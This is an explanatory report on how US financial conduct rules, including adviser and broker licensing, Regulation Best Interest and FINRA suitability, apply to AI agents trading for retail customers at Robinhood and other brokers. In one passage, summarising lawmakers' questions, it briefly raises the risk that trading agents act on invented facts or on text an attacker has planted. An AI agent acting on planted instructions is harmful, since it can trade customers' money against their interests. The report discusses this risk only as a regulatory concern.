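# How financial conduct rules apply to AI agents that act for customers

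## AI agents in finance and the bodies that regulate them

An AI agent is software built on a general AI model, such as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic sell, that plans steps towards a goal and takes actions without a person approving each one. In retail finance, those actions include buying shares, rebalancing a portfolio and paying a shop with an ordinary customer's money. Several American brokers opened their platforms to such agents during 2026. Most of the rules that apply to agents are older, and legislators and regulators wrote them for human advisers and brokers, and for statistical models that return the same answer to the same question. Some of these rules are easy to apply to agents, but others depend on facts that are hard to establish when an agent does the trading, such as who gave the advice or why the order was placed.

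### How an agent differs from earlier software

Automated investing is older than AI agents. A robo-adviser is a regulated adviser whose software gives the customer a questionnaire, picks a portfolio from the answers (usually by fixed rules) and rebalances it when the holdings drift from their targets. A trading algorithm has the narrower job of buying and selling under conditions a programmer has specified. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field for the non-profit FinRegLab, classes trading bots as a simple early form of agent because they act on their own but within limits someone set in advance.

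The newer agents start from much looser instructions. One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a guide for the broker's customers, is to buy $100 of a stock each time its price drops by 2% or more in a day, which any trading algorithm could do. But another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. That leaves the model to decide which reports to read, what counts as little-known, how many companies to buy and how much of each.

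A language model by itself only produces text. To act, an agent calls tools, which are small programs that fetch a price, read an account balance or submit an order. Many of the new products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. An agent can also search the web and change its plan based on what it finds, so its trades may depend on material that neither the customer nor the broker has seen.

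An agent's behaviour is hard to reproduce. Its model samples from possible outputs, so the same instruction can lead to different trades on different days. The model's supplier may also update it without consulting those who use it. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, ran an experiment on credit data in which a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lender's cut-off. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original refusal. Han also argues that the arrangement of several agents working together acts as a hidden layer of policy, because changing which agent acts first, or what information each one receives, can change the decision while the model stays the same. The experiment concerned loans, so it does not directly show how often a trading agent's decisions would change. But an agent that runs on a hosted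 model from OpenAI or Anthropic is exposed to updates in the same way, and a broker trying to explain a disputed trade six months later would face much the same difficulty.

An AI agent is also harder to test than a fraud-screening model, which a bank can check by running it on past transactions and comparing its outputs with what happened. Quick and colleagues point out that testing each component of an agent separately may reveal little about how the components behave together, or how they respond to events and to other people's software.

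Agents are hard to distinguish from their predecessors, partly because firms also use the word "agent" for chatbots that give advice but cannot act on it. Han's scale of delegated authority is more useful than the label. Its four levels are assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. In wealth management, a system at the first level finds information for a customer, at the second it suggests an allocation, at the third it carries out a rebalance the customer has agreed to, and at the fourth it rebalances without asking. The same model can work at any of these levels. In Robinhood's own in-app agents, a single setting determines which of the last two levels applies.

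### What is on the market

Public, an American brokerage app, began rolling out a product called Agents on 31 March 2026, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, a review for the comparison site Finder. Customers must approve an agent before it goes live, and it stays inside Public's own system. Robinhood followed on 27 May with agentic trading accounts, to which customers connect an agent from another company. These accounts handled only shares at first. Robinhood soon added options, and on 1 July it confirmed that crypto would be next.

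Coinbase, the crypto exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June, with strict user-set limits on trade size and spending. SoFi launched Composer in late June, just after acquiring Composer Securities. Composer follows rules that the customer sets and can test against past data before switching them on, so it is closer to a traditional trading algorithm than to an agent that trades at its own discretion.

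Robinhood also introduced a credit card for agents on 27 May. According to American Banker's *Robinhood's bet on agentic trading and purchasing is 'wake-up call'*, the agent pays with a virtual version of the Robinhood Gold Card, which Coastal Community Bank issues on the Visa network. The customer sets a spending limit and decides whether to approve each purchase. Quartz (2026) reported that the virtual card does not expose the underlying card's number or give access to the rest of the customer's account. The payment firms Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for agents, but Fortune (2026) described Robinhood, which had around 700,000 Gold customers at the time, as the first big retail brand to do so.

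On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which removed most of the technical work for customers. The agents are built into its app and need no outside AI subscription. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account, picks a model and types instructions in plain English. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) reports seeing a demonstration that offered a choice of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and says roughly 29 million customers would get access. Robinhood also promised a feature called Loops, a standing instruction that the agent repeats around the clock.

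Customers have been quick to open agent accounts, but the sums are still small. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts at Robinhood by early July, when the company had 27.7 million customers. By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened one. On the earnings call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agent accounts held over $250 million, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about $1,700 per customer with an account, and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform. By comparison, the robo-adviser that Robinhood added in 2025 had drawn $1.6 billion from more than 285,000 customers by late April.

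Robinhood announced nearly 30 million daily uses of its tools, which include requests for market data and account details as well as orders. Roberts wrote that agents were transacting on the platform that often. Thirty million uses a day is about 200 for each customer with an account, which looks far more like software checking prices than like people's trades. This fits what a Robinhood vice president told The Information in July, that customers were mostly experimenting and some seemed to use the accounts more for research than for trading. Others were racing different agents against each other.

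### One trade, from link to off switch

To have Claude or ChatGPT trade at Robinhood, a customer adds Robinhood's MCP address to the AI program's settings and logs in to Robinhood to authorise the connection. Robinhood then prompts the customer to open an agentic account. The customer must already have an ordinary individual account in good standing. Robinhood classes the agentic account as self-directed, the type in which the customer makes the investment decisions and no adviser manages the money.

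The main protection in the design is that the agent can trade only in the new account, which is empty until the customer moves money into it. However, the agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of every account the customer holds at Robinhood. Once that information reaches the AI company, that company's terms govern what happens to it.

The agent then does its research, chooses an order and sends it through the connection. If the customer has asked to approve trades, the agent waits for approval. If the customer has told it to trade alone, the order goes straight to Robinhood Financial, a broker-dealer (a firm registered in the United States to execute securities trades for customers or for itself), and a sister company clears it. Robinhood charges no commission on shares. According to The Information, it earns money from the trading firms and exchanges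 to which it sends customers' orders, so agents that trade more often can bring the broker more revenue whether or not the customer does well.

The customer's phone shows a notification after the trade, so it can help the customer prevent later trades but not that one. The app also logs the agent's activity, profits and losses. The customer can disconnect the agent at any time, which blocks further orders but does not reverse share purchases already made. Robinhood warns customers that an agent's strategy may move quickly and be difficult to stop in real time.

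### Firm-run and customer-connected agents

The trade just described involved a customer-connected agent, which is a third party's agent that the customer links to their own brokerage or card account. The customer has one contract with the broker and another with the AI company. The broker knows the customer and holds the money, but it did not choose the model or write the instruction. The AI company supplies the model and may have no financial licence. To the broker, the order looks much like one the customer typed in, and brokers treat it that way in their terms, where they also disclaim any control over the agent.

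A firm-run agent is one that a regulated financial firm supplies or operates for its customers. Because a single firm chooses the software, shapes what it can do and offers it to the public, that firm is an obvious party to hold legally responsible. Most duties in this field fall on whoever gives advice, recommends a trade or manages an account, and it is easier to argue that a firm has done one of these things when the agent belongs to it. Quick and colleagues similarly distinguish between uses of agents driven by financial providers and uses that depend on consumers adopting agents themselves.

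Public runs its Agents itself. Coinbase for Agents lets customers connect their own agents, as Robinhood's accounts did when they opened in May. Some companies now offer both options. Public, for example, also lets customers connect an outside agent through MCP.

Robinhood's in-app agents are hard to classify. Robinhood hosts them, chooses which models are available, supplies the market data and sells add-on data services for them, so they would ordinarily count as firm-run. Yet the disclosures on the product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describe third-party agents that Robinhood does not supervise, and executives maintain that hosting an agent is not giving advice. It is unsettled whether a regulator would accept that for a product inside the broker's own app.

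### Who regulates what

A single financial app can answer to a surprising number of authorities. At the foot of its help pages Robinhood lists a broker-dealer, a registered investment adviser, a futures firm, a crypto company with a New York licence and a money transmitter, plus two outside banks that issue its cards. An agent that sells shares in the morning and buys trainers in the afternoon has crossed from one set of regulators to another. These are the bodies that matter most here:

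- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency for securities markets. It writes and enforces the rules for broker-dealers and for the larger investment advisers, meaning people or firms paid to advise on securities. The states register most of the smaller ones.
- The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that almost every broker-dealer serving the public must join. It writes rules for its members under the SEC's oversight, inspects them and can fine or expel them.
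- The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises bank holding companies and those state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System.
- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits. It also supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System.
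- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the federal rules on consumer payments, cards and loans, including those on unauthorised transactions.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms in Britain treat their customers and keep markets fair. It also checks the financial soundness of the many firms that the Bank of England does not supervise.

Lawyers divide these bodies' rules into conduct rules and prudential rules. Conduct rules govern how a firm treats its customers, including whether its recommendations suit them, whether it discloses its conflicts of interest, and whether it handles their orders properly. Prudential rules are meant to keep the firm itself sound, for instance by making it hold enough capital to survive losses. In this area, the SEC and FINRA do mostly conduct work and the three bank regulators do mostly prudential work, though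 all of them do some of each.

The distinction between prudential and conduct regulation matters for agents because an agent can harm customers without threatening the firm's finances. An agent that loses a customer's savings on bad trades barely changes the broker's balance sheet. A prudential examiner might find nothing wrong, while a conduct examiner would want to know who recommended the trades. If thousands of customers then won refunds, the same failure would become a prudential problem as well. Many agents with similar training could also buy or sell the same thing at once and make prices swing, a danger that doesn't fit neatly into either category.

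"Supervision" has two meanings in financial regulation. Firm supervision is a company's oversight of its own staff and systems, which FINRA Rule 3110 requires of brokers. Regulatory supervision is the ongoing inspection of firms by public examiners, who can demand changes before anyone suffers a loss.

Regulatory documents also differ in legal force. Statutes and the formal agency rules made under them are binding, and a firm can be punished simply for breaking one. Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's rule on what brokers owe retail customers when making recommendations, is one such rule. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the rules or what its examiners would like to see. One example is the bank regulators' guidance on managing model risk, reissued in April 2026 as SR 26-2. A bank does not break the law merely by departing from it, but few banks would ignore it, since their examiners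 have read it.

An enforcement order binds only the firm it names. Most orders are settlements, in which no court has tested the regulator's reading of the law. Other firms still study them closely because they show what the regulator is prepared to punish.

Much of the public argument about agents has so far taken place in documents with no legal force. On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agentic trading, as Miczulski recounts. They asked, among other things, when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in 2025. Neither the letter nor the withdrawn proposal places any duty on brokers.

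## When an agent, its developer or its platform needs a licence

Most conduct duties in American securities law fall on investment advisers and brokers, and most of those duties do not arise if nobody involved in a trade is legally either one. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot register as either, so only the people and companies around it could qualify: the broker that opens its platform to agents, the AI developer that supplies the model, a start-up that sells an agent built for trading, and the customer who writes the instructions.

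### The two definitions

The U.S. Code (2010) defines an investment adviser as anyone who "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others", in speech or in writing, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, splits the definition into three elements: the person is paid, does it as a business, and supplies advice, recommendations, reports or analyses about securities. All three are required, so someone who gives a friend a stock tip for free is not an adviser. A firm that meets the definition must register with the SEC or a state unless an exemption applies.

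The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as someone in the business of "effecting transactions in securities" for other people's accounts. A broker generally has to register before inducing anyone to trade. The Act does not list what counts as "effecting" a transaction, so lawyers look for typical signs, such as soliciting particular trades, taking or routing orders, handling customers' money, and charging a fee on each transaction.

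The adviser test is thus mainly about what someone tells customers, and the broker test about what someone does to make a trade happen. An agent that picks a share and then orders it does both within seconds, and different companies may be behind the two steps. (British law gets to a similar problem by another route, a list of activities that need authorisation.)

### The publisher's exclusion

Newspapers also sell advice about shares, but Congress did not want to license them. The Advisers Act therefore excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication of "general and regular circulation".

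The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985. The SEC, which had already issued an order against Lowe, sued to stop him and his companies from selling nominally twice-monthly newsletters of investment advice and market commentary. The trial court mostly refused to stop him, but the appeals court sided with the SEC, holding that the Investment Advisers Act did not distinguish between personal advice and impersonal advice in a publication. The Supreme Court held that it did, and that Lowe's newsletters fell within the Act's exclusion for publishers. The concurring justices would have protected him on free-speech grounds instead.

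Wilson Sonsini's *Information or Advice?* summarises the ruling as three conditions. The advice must be impersonal, the commentary must be genuine and disinterested, and the publication must come out regularly rather than in response to market events.

In *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied the exclusion to a website far more interactive than a newsletter. Subscribers to the investment site Seeking Alpha argued that it was an unregistered adviser and sought their money back. The site let them compare investments according to their own styles and preferences. According to Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha*, it also had a proprietary "quant" rating system, grades for thousands of securities, and email alerts about the stocks in portfolios that subscribers had linked to the service. The judge still treated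 it as a publisher and dismissed the case. Greenberg Traurig's *No Need for Seeking Alpha to Seek Registration* explains that the court also accepted that a publication can be "regular" when its publisher updates it after breaking news.

That favours financial software, but it probably doesn't cover an agent. Seeking Alpha's grades were about the stocks, and the link to a portfolio only determined which grades a subscriber heard about. A connected agent decides what a particular customer should buy at that moment and can base the choice on the customer's own account, so its advice is hard to call impersonal.

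### The customer and the start-up

Customers who trade only their own money need no licence, however elaborate their prompts, because they don't advise other people or place orders for them. Charging other people for the prompts could change that. Debevoise mentions a Reddit user who wrote a ChatGPT prompt for options trading, with parameters for profit, loss, risk and sector weights. If such a user sold the same prompt to every buyer, the business would look a lot like Lowe's newsletter, but tailoring the prompt to each buyer's savings and debts, or running the agent on buyers' accounts for a fee, would put the user in the advice business.

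A start-up that sells a trading agent is the party most likely to need a licence. It is paid, trading is its whole business, and its agent gives advice about securities by selecting them for each customer's account. Robo-advisers already register as advisers for doing this with simpler software. The start-up may not be able to rely on the exclusion for publishers. After the Seeking Alpha ruling, Katten's lawyers cautioned that operators of auto-trading platforms who rely on that exclusion should be careful not to give regulated advice (Mondaq, 2024).

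The adviser test is harder to apply if the software only carries out rules the customer wrote. A program that buys $100 of a stock after every 2% fall gives no opinion about the stock. Stradley Ronon's *ChatGPT Is My Investment Adviser*, written in February 2023, raised the possibility that an AI service is comparable to calculating technology, which has in the past fallen outside the adviser definition. But a language model will also accept an instruction such as "find me something promising in AI", which leaves the choice of stock to the software. The start-up cannot know in advance which kind of instruction its customers will give, so it would be risky to base its licensing position on the assumption that they will all write precise rules.

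The start-up may also be a broker, but this is less certain. In Debevoise's view, anyone who develops or operates a tool meant to help other people place trades could be one, depending on how many of the usual signs of a broker are present. Charging a flat monthly subscription makes the start-up less likely to count as a broker, while taking a cut of each trade makes it more likely. The start-up may need to register even though every order ends up at a registered broker, because passing customers' orders to another broker may itself require registration.

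### The broker and its disclaimers

Robinhood Financial is already a registered broker-dealer, so the platform clearly counts as a broker. It is less clear whether it also gives advice when it lets agents connect. The Advisers Act excludes brokers whose advice is solely incidental to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. A broker can therefore recommend a share without becoming an adviser, although Reg BI applies to the recommendation. A broker that only supplies a connection can reasonably argue that it has neither made a recommendation nor become an adviser.

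Robinhood has written its terms to support that argument. It tells customers in its guide that "all investment decisions are yours" when they use an agent to place orders. On its product page, it adds that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, doesn't guarantee that their output is accurate or suitable, and isn't responsible for losses. The words "recommend" and "supervise" matter most because brokers have legal duties attached to both.

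Such terms can affect whether the company or the customer bears a loss, but they can't determine whether the company has complied with securities law. Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, and Husch Blackwell lawyers make the similar point on LexBlog that Robinhood's disclosures do not eliminate the harder regulatory questions. A disclaimer is still some evidence of what the parties understood, so a customer who has clicked past "we do not recommend these agents" will struggle to show that the broker recommended one.

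The evidence still has to fit the facts, and some of them are awkward for Robinhood. Finder reports that Robinhood's support team can resolve disputes by comparing what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. This is a review after a complaint rather than live monitoring of trades, but it shows that Robinhood can see more of what agents do than "does not monitor" suggests.

The disclaimers fit the in-app agents less well. Before launching them, Robinhood had employees test one under its *AI Agent Agreement*; the customer terms may differ. In the agreement, Robinhood called the agent a "first-party experience" running on an Anthropic model, and said that the company operated the surrounding platform, including the tools and the account connection. Robinhood logged every prompt, output and action, partly to monitor compliance, and let testers install only the add-on skills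 it had approved. Yet it also stated, in capitals, that the agent was not an investment adviser and gave no recommendations. It reasoned that the model generated the output while the employee directed the strategy.

That reasoning works reasonably well for the 2% rule. But when a customer asks the agent to find little-known companies, it means treating the customer as having made a choice they may first learn about from a notification. Robinhood takes the same position on its Cortex assistant, a chat feature that can start trades but cannot choose them as freely as an agent can. One section of Robinhood's *Cortex Assistant Disclosure* is headed "Not Investment Advice; No Recommendations".

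### Software that only prepares a trade

The SEC's staff have said when software can help people trade without its maker registering as a broker, but their statement is about crypto. The Division of Trading and Markets issued it on 13 April 2026, and Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026) reproduces it in full. The statement covers websites and apps that turn a trade the user has specified (buy or sell, which asset, how much, at what price) into code. The user's own wallet, to which only the user holds the keys, then signs the code and sends it to a blockchain. The staff will not object if the companies behind these interfaces operate without registration, provided they meet a set of conditions (12 by the count in Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026)).

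Several of the conditions read almost as a description of what an AI agent is not:

- The provider must not solicit any specific trade.
- The software must run on objective parameters that the provider has disclosed in advance and that outsiders can verify independently.
- Beyond preparing the trade, the interface must not exercise discretion over the transaction or the market information it shows.
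- It may not even comment on the available routes for a trade, for example by labelling one the "best price".

The staff also withheld the relief from anyone who makes recommendations, holds users' money, executes trades, or takes or routes orders.

An agent that chooses its own shares fails the condition on discretion and very likely the one on recommendations. Any agent built on a large language model would have difficulty meeting the verification condition, because nobody can read off the parameters the model used to choose a trade. An agent following the 2% rule comes closer to meeting the conditions, but it would still need software that an outsider could check. The statement also covers only crypto securities in wallets that users control themselves, so it does not protect an agent trading ordinary shares through Robinhood.

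It may still matter as a precedent. The staff allowed providers to charge a fixed percentage of each trade, although Latham & Watkins notes that per-transaction pay has long been a hallmark of a broker. If the SEC applied the same thinking to shares, a start-up could charge per trade without a licence as long as its customers made every decision, but it would lose that protection as soon as its agent made one. That would be a fairly sensible place to draw the line, but it would be difficult to police in a product that accepts any instruction in plain English.

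The statement has weak legal standing because it is the view of staff rather than a rule of the Commission. Pillsbury, another law firm, stresses that the staff only said they "will not object". The statement lapses after five years unless the Commission acts. SIFMA, a trade body for brokers and other securities firms, wants a formal rule instead. Its *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026) calls the statement a major change from the historical reading of "broker" and warns that the providers would be outside the SEC's surveillance, so harm might be discovered only after it had happened. SIFMA's members pay for registration and would be competing with firms that don't, so they have a commercial reason to object. Their point about surveillance is still right, and would be more pressing for agents, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

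### The Foster–Sherman letter and the SEC's position

Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman led the letter that House Democrats sent to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on 23 June. The copy from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) carries seven names. The press release a day later, Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), lists an eighth, Brittany Pettersen. The members wrote that brokers' disclaimers "create uncertainty regarding legal responsibility" among brokers, AI developers and investors, and asked for written answers by 31 July. Their 13 questions fall into five groups:

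- Two are about what happened before launch: whether the SEC consulted the brokers and the AI companies, and whether it gave any of them formal approval or relief.
- Two are about guardrails, such as limits on funding and order size, trade approvals, transaction logs, and restrictions on a model's access to customer data.
- Four are about legal status. The members asked what liability developers bear, whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent reduces the broker's own obligations, when an agent or its developer must register, and whether those who provide or control agents must act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records.
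- Four are about the technology. They cover whether particular models are able to comply with securities law, what rules govern developers' use of customer data, whether similar agents might trade as a herd, and whether agents might act on invented facts or on text that an attacker has planted.
- The last is whether the SEC has enough power to deal with all this or needs new legislation.

The SEC does not appear to have answered the letter. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post dated 13 August, reports finding no public reply, and none seems to have surfaced since. The SEC could have replied to the members privately. It also has no duty to hurry, because the letter is a request from the minority party, not a subpoena.

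Atkins had given his general view before the letter arrived. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, on 4 March 2026, he called the SEC's mandate to protect investors "technology neutral". On what companies should disclose about AI, he said that prescriptive mandates are not the answer to every emerging technology. He discussed "agentic finance" in a speech published in May, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He acknowledged that opaque models make it harder to tell how decisions are reached and by whom, and that errors could spread quickly through widely used tools. But he rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime, and said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

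That principle is usable when a firm runs the agent but, as the elmerdata.ai post points out, it leaves open who deployed an agent that a customer connected. The broker, the AI company and the customer can each say, with some justification, that one of the others did.

In the same speech, Atkins cited the April staff statement and proposed to reconsider how the definitions of broker and dealer apply. He was discussing blockchain-based markets, so his proposal is weak evidence of a plan for AI agents, though a new definition could still affect them if the Commission worded it broadly. The SEC's rulemaking agenda, published in July, contains no sign of wider licensing. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* describes the agenda as focused on reducing compliance burdens rather than widening the regulatory perimeter. The Block's *SEC plans crypto rule changes for exchanges and broker dealers*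 highlights changes to broker rules on capital, customer assets and record-keeping, which are meant to settle how those rules apply to crypto.

### Should AI developers need a licence?

The AI developer is the hardest of the four to classify. It charges for its model, and the model will recommend a share if someone asks. But it is doubtful whether a company that sells one product for writing code, planning holidays and drafting letters is "in the business" of advising on securities. As for being a broker, the developer's model sends the order, but the developer holds none of the customer's money and, on an ordinary subscription, earns the same whether or not the customer trades. The Husch Blackwell lawyers consider it unsettled whether either definition covers the developer. They think the SEC may end up deciding case by case who the adviser is, through enforcement actions that could take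 years to litigate.

Those who want developers covered by the rules argue from competition and fairness. A human adviser who tells a client to sell must act in that client's interest, disclose conflicts and keep records, but an AI company whose model gives the same answer to a million people may have none of these duties. The House Democrats complained that such firms have "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework" while their systems make or enable consequential investment decisions. They worried that training data may tilt a model towards certain companies or products, and that a model may lack information about when a customer will need the money. Human advisers can have the same problems, which is a large part of why they have duties. If the unlicensed product is also cheaper, customers will tend to move to it and lose the protection of those duties.

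The opposing argument is that a general-purpose tool does not become an adviser because of what one user does with it. Spreadsheet makers do not need a licence, even though people use spreadsheets to plan their retirements. A duty to know each customer's finances would also require an AI company to ask users about their savings whenever they mentioned a share. Most users would find this intrusive, and many would give false answers. The Solana Policy Institute (2026), a crypto advocacy group, has made a related argument to the SEC that blockchain programs which never take custody of anyone's assets lack the characteristics of a securities intermediary. There is also a constitutional argument based on *Lowe*, in which the Supreme Court found that Congress, sensitive to the First Amendment, did not want to regulate the press by licensing impersonal publishing (quoted in the Maine Legislature's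 notes on state securities law).

*Lowe* protects developers less than it appears to, because the Court said in the same passage that Congress did mean to regulate personalised advice. A model that has just read someone's brokerage account can give advice as personal as any human's. Developers have a better defence under the "in the business" element, which depends on how they behave. That defence is strong for a company whose model occasionally answers questions about shares, but much weaker if the company advertises the model for trading, builds features for portfolio management or takes a share of a broker's revenue.

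On that reading, the existing definitions cover most of the companies they should. The developer of a general model doesn't need a licence, but a company that packages one for trading does, whether it is a start-up or a broker with agents in its app. The definitions leave a gap when a customer connects an ordinary Claude or ChatGPT subscription to a brokerage account. The developer sold a general tool, the broker supplied a connection, and neither packaged the model for trading. The broker is the only licensed firm involved, and it denies having recommended anything.

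## Suitability and best-interest rules for recommendations

A broker's most important duties to a retail customer depend on its having made a recommendation, so a broker that denies recommending anything is denying that it had those duties. When customers pick their own investments, an American broker must handle the order properly but does not have to ask whether the purchase is a good idea. If the broker recommends the investment, it must have a sound reason to think the investment fits the customer. FINRA Rule 2111 and the SEC's Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) impose this requirement. Both rules were written mostly with human brokers in mind, many of whom earned a commission on every trade.

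### The two rules and whom they cover

Rule 2111 took effect in 2012. It requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommended trade or investment strategy is suitable for the customer. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* divides this into three tests:

- **Reasonable basis.** The broker must understand the investment's risks and rewards, and have grounds to think it suits at least some investors.
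- **Customer-specific.** The broker must have grounds to think it suits this particular customer.
- **Quantitative.** A series of recommended trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one is fine by itself.

A fund that uses borrowed money to double the market's daily moves could pass the reasonable-basis test because some traders have a use for it, but it would fail the customer-specific test for someone who soon needs the cash for a house deposit. Forty trades in a month, each sensible on its own, could fail the quantitative test if their combined cost leaves the customer little chance of a profit.

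The SEC adopted Reg BI in June 2019, and brokers have had to comply since 30 June 2020. The text, in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, requires a broker making a recommendation to act in the customer's best interest and not to put its own interest first. A broker satisfies the rule by meeting four obligations:

- **Disclosure.** Before or when it makes the recommendation, the broker must tell the customer in writing about its role, its fees, any limits on what it recommends and its conflicts of interest.
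- **Care.** The broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill. This obligation contains all three of FINRA's tests, with "best interest" in place of "suitable".
- **Conflict of interest.** The broker must have written policies to identify its conflicts and either disclose or eliminate them. It must also reduce those that tempt individual employees, and ban sales contests and quotas that push specific securities within a limited period.
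- **Compliance.** The broker must have written policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the whole rule.

The move from "suitable" to "best interest" was smaller than it looks, because many earlier decisions had already required recommendations to be consistent with customers' best interests, according to FINRA's FAQ on Rule 2111. Reg BI's larger additions are written disclosures and policies on conflicts of interest. Lawyers at Debevoise also stress that a broker must be able to show how its recommendation compares with reasonably available alternatives.

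Reg BI applies when a broker makes a recommendation to a person who uses it mainly for personal, family or household purposes, which covers nearly everyone who would use a retail trading agent. Since FINRA amended Rule 2111 in 2020, that rule has not applied where Reg BI does, so it now matters mainly for companies, charities and other institutions. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty instead. Reg BI and Rule 2111 are limited to securities, so an agent's advice to buy bitcoin generally falls outside them, but under FINRA's FAQ a recommendation to sell shares to pay for another investment is covered.

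In *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, Almazora (2026) reported in October that brokers faced new reviews of their compliance with Reg BI.

### What counts as a recommendation

Neither the SEC's best-interest rule nor FINRA's suitability rule defines "recommendation". According to the SEC's compliance guide for small firms, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), relevant factors include whether someone could reasonably view a message as a "call to action" and whether it would influence an investor to trade a particular security. FINRA gave similar principles in a January 2011 notice. The test is objective, so a broker's intentions don't settle whether a message is a recommendation. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer and one security, the more likely it is to be a recommendation, and several messages that aren't recommendations individually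 can amount to one together. The same test applies whether a person or a computer program started the communication.

According to the FAQ, a brochure that explains the risks and benefits of borrowing to buy shares is generally not a recommendation, but telling a customer to borrow is. Suggesting that a customer buy shares in high-dividend companies or take up day trading counts as recommending a strategy, even if the broker doesn't name a company. So does explicitly suggesting that a customer keep a share they already own.

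These duties don't apply to an order that the customer starts, because the customer has not relied on the broker's judgement. Someone who opens an app and buys Tesla shares has made the choice and only wants the broker to carry it out. A broker that had to vet every such order would need to know every customer's finances and charge for the work, so cheap online brokerage depends on the exemption. Vetting would also sometimes stop adults from taking risks they understood.

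But the argument for the exemption assumes that if the broker didn't choose the investment, the customer did. When the customer uses an agent, it can be that neither did. A customer who types "find me something promising in AI" and leaves the agent to pick a share has not chosen it, and the broker may not have either.

### A firm-run agent that proposes a trade

Suppose a broker's own agent reviews a customer's holdings, suggests selling half of the Nvidia shares to buy a bond fund, and displays an "approve" button. This is clearly a recommendation, because it names the securities, is tailored to the customer and invites action. The SEC has held that a customer's approval does not by itself make a recommendation suitable.

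Robinhood took a different view in its testing agreement, which made each tester "solely responsible for determining the suitability" of any investment. Its argument that the output comes from an outside model is weak if the public product works the same way. A broker that shows a customer a suggestion in its own app, with a button to act on it, can't easily disown that suggestion on the grounds that it bought the model from Anthropic. Debevoise's lawyers say there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence.

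As with licensing, the customer's instruction matters more than who built the model. If the customer types "buy $100 of Apple", the approval screen is only an order form. If the customer asks for the cheapest fund that tracks the S&P 500, the agent is mostly looking up a fact. But if the customer asks for "something promising", the agent's answer is a recommendation in any ordinary sense.

Reg BI's duties then apply, and some are awkward to apply to software. FINRA's FAQ warns that a broker who doesn't understand an investment can break the reasonable-basis test even if the firm's product committee approved it. An agent has no individual broker behind each proposal, so the firm itself would have to understand the strategies, including any the model has just put together from the news. Debevoise recommends tools that can identify which information led to a selection and how much each piece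 contributed, but many models cannot do this reliably.

The conflict obligation also has a gap, because it requires firms to reduce conflicts that give a "natural person" working for the broker an incentive to put the broker's interest first. An AI agent gets no bonus, so if a firm tuned its agent to favour products that earned the firm more, the conflict would be the firm's own, and the firm could generally disclose it rather than reduce it. The firm would still break the rule if it put its own interest ahead of the customer's, but a regulator would need evidence of how the firm had tuned the agent.

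### A firm-run agent that executes a trade

FINRA and the SEC have held that human brokers who trade in a customer's account without informing the customer have implicitly recommended the trades. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that trades without asking, even though it never proposes a trade to the customer.

The precedent is helpful but not a perfect match. A customer who switches off trade approvals has agreed that the agent may act without asking, and receives a notification afterwards. A broker could argue that the customer's standing instruction makes every trade the customer's own, but this is much less persuasive when the agent picks the share. Otherwise the same agent could choose the same share for the same reasons and owe the customer a duty of care with approvals on, but nothing with approvals off. The customer who gets no chance to object would have less protection.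 (Trading without approval also raises the question of fiduciary duty, because the agent then exercises discretion.)

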